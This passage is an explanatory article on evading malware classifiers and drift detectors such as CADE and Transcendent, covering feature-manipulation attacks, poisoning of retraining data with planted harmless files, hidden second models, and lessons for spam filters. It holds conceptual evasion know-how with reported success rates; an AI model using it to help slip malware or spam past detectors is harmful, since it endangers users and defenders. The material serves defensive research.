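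A simplified example shows why a change can fool the classifier but not CADE. Suppose a single number describes each file. Malware is centred on 0, harmless files are centred on 10, and the classifier labels anything above 5 harmless. The median distance of harmless files from their centre is 1, with a MAD of 0.5. If an attacker moves a malicious file to 9, the classifier labels it harmless and its CADE score is 0. If the attacker moves it to 30, giving it more of the harmless features than any real harmless program has, the classifier rates it even more likely to be harmless, but its CADE score is (20 − 1)/0.5, or 38.

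Transcendent treats the same file differently if it measures distance from the boundary. At 9, the file is closer to the boundary than most harmless files, so its credibility is about 0.25. At 30, it is further away than all of them, so its credibility is 1. This matches a result from Yang, Lie and Papernot. When Transcendent used the autoencoder's compressed version of each file, large changes found with the substitute classifier worked better than those found with a substitute autoencoder, the reverse of the result for CADE.

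They also tried Transcendent with the classifier's own internal representation of each file. On Windows files, the attacks succeeded much more often than with the autoencoder, and the choice of substitute mattered less. Tying a drift detector closely to the classifier would answer the objection to CADE, but this result suggests that it also makes the detector more likely to fail on the same files as the classifier.

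### Planting harmless files in the training data

In a second set of attacks, Yang, Lie and Papernot poisoned the training data. The attackers made the same change to harmless programs and let the defender collect them from platforms where anyone can upload files. The defender correctly labelled them harmless and retrained both models. The classifier could then learn to treat the change as a sign of a harmless program, so the attackers made the same change to their malware.

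Against the classifier alone, poisoning helped most when the change was small. For Android apps with 50 changed features, planting 4,000 apps raised the success rate of the attack based on the substitute classifier from 72.1% to 87.8%. The largest changes left little room for improvement. For Windows files, changes found with the small autoencoder worked slightly less well after poisoning, at 91.3% with 1,000 planted files compared with 95.6% without poisoning. Planting more files made little difference here, since 100 gave 87.1%.

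Planting more files could make the attack less successful against CADE, a drift detector that uses an autoencoder. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder having to reconstruct every training file. Room near the centre of the harmless class is limited, so when many similar files are planted, training moves files with the attackers' change further out. If this is right, those files should lie further from the centre as the number of planted files grows. The table gives their average distance from the centre in CADE's compressed space with the fewest planted files (100 for Windows, 500 for Android) and the most (1,000 and 4,000).

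| Files and size of CADE's autoencoder | Change from substitute classifier | Change from large autoencoder | Change from small autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 1.77 to 1.67 | 1.05 to 1.78 | 1.15 to 2.33 |
| Windows, large | 0.172 to 0.143 | 0.229 to 0.148 | 0.631 to 0.592 |
| Android, small | 1.03 to 0.87 | 1.97 to 2.18 | 1.88 to 1.98 |
| Android, large | 0.79 to 0.89 | 1.72 to 2.35 | 1.72 to 2.39 |

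The explanation fits the attacks that used a substitute autoencoder, except on Windows files when CADE had the large autoencoder and therefore more room. It doesn't fit most attacks that used the substitute classifier, because the distance usually fell in those attacks. This may be because only the attacks with substitute autoencoders are designed to push files into the crowded area around the centre. On Android apps with the small version of CADE, poisoning based on the substitute autoencoders was much less successful than poisoning based on the substitute classifier.

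The experiment gave the attackers a large advantage because they supplied every file the defender added during retraining. Real retraining data would also contain new harmless programs and new malware, and it is unclear how much these would weaken the attack.

### A hidden second model

CADE scores a file by its distance from the nearest class, even if the classifier assigned the file to a different one. A malicious file that stays close to the centre of the malware class therefore does not count as drifted, even if the classifier has just labelled it harmless. The score does not reflect this disagreement between the two models, but an operator could send the file to an analyst on that basis alone.

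*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a defence that trains two models on different features of the same data. Only the first model gives verdicts, so an attacker who sends test inputs learns nothing directly about the second. If the attacker alters the features that the first model relies on, the two models disagree more often. A marked rise in disagreement signals an attack before anyone has labelled the new data, and the operator then obtains labels and retrains. On data streams with simulated attacks, the defence needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

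Chinavle and colleagues had used disagreement between classifiers in a similar way to decide when to retrain their spam-blog classifiers. Keeping one model hidden adds protection against attackers who learn by testing the filter, such as those who ran First-N on the Hotmail filters. It may protect less against attackers like those in the 2026 study, who never tested the defender's models and relied on substitutes trained on similar data. They could also train a substitute for the hidden model if they guessed its features. An attack that changes both models' features consistently would also cause less disagreement.

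### What should carry over to spam

Excessive changes probably have the same effect in email. A message padded with 400 common words may score far below a spam filter's threshold and still look unlike any ordinary message. A detector that measures distance from the centre of ham could flag it, whereas one that measures distance from the threshold would rate it as exceptionally typical ham. A spammer who adds just enough ordinary text might get past both. The Android results are the better guide to email because each feature is present or absent, like a word in a message, and the attackers could add any of them.

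Spammers have more freedom than these malware authors because they can also remove words or rewrite the whole message. Email text has no equivalent to the limit of 17 changeable features in Windows files.

The poisoning results depend more on how defenders collect malware. Security companies collect harmless files from public platforms, so an attacker can supply files that are correctly labeled harmless. Spammers can rarely do the same, because recipients usually label their messages as spam.

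A mail service would also find it hard to copy the inspection by analysts. The 500 inspected files were about 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. At a service that handles a million messages a day, inspecting 8% would mean reading 80,000 messages a day, many of them private. The service could ask recipients for labels instead. It could not simply block the flagged messages, because a drift detector would also flag legitimate mail on new subjects. Barbero and colleagues suggest a milder response for cases where false positives do a lot of harm, such as asking the owner of a suspicious account to solve a simple puzzle instead of closing the account.

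Malware detectors can also run a file in isolation and record what it does. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers find behaviour much harder to change than strings or file headers, because the program still has to do its damage. On Windows files from 2019 and 2020, the F1 score of a classifier that did not run the files fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. Trident combined that classifier with rules about behaviour and a language model's analysis of the behaviour reports, and its score stayed at 0.975 without retraining. An email's text can't be run, so a spam filter would have to look for comparable evidence in what happens when it follows a link or opens an attachment.
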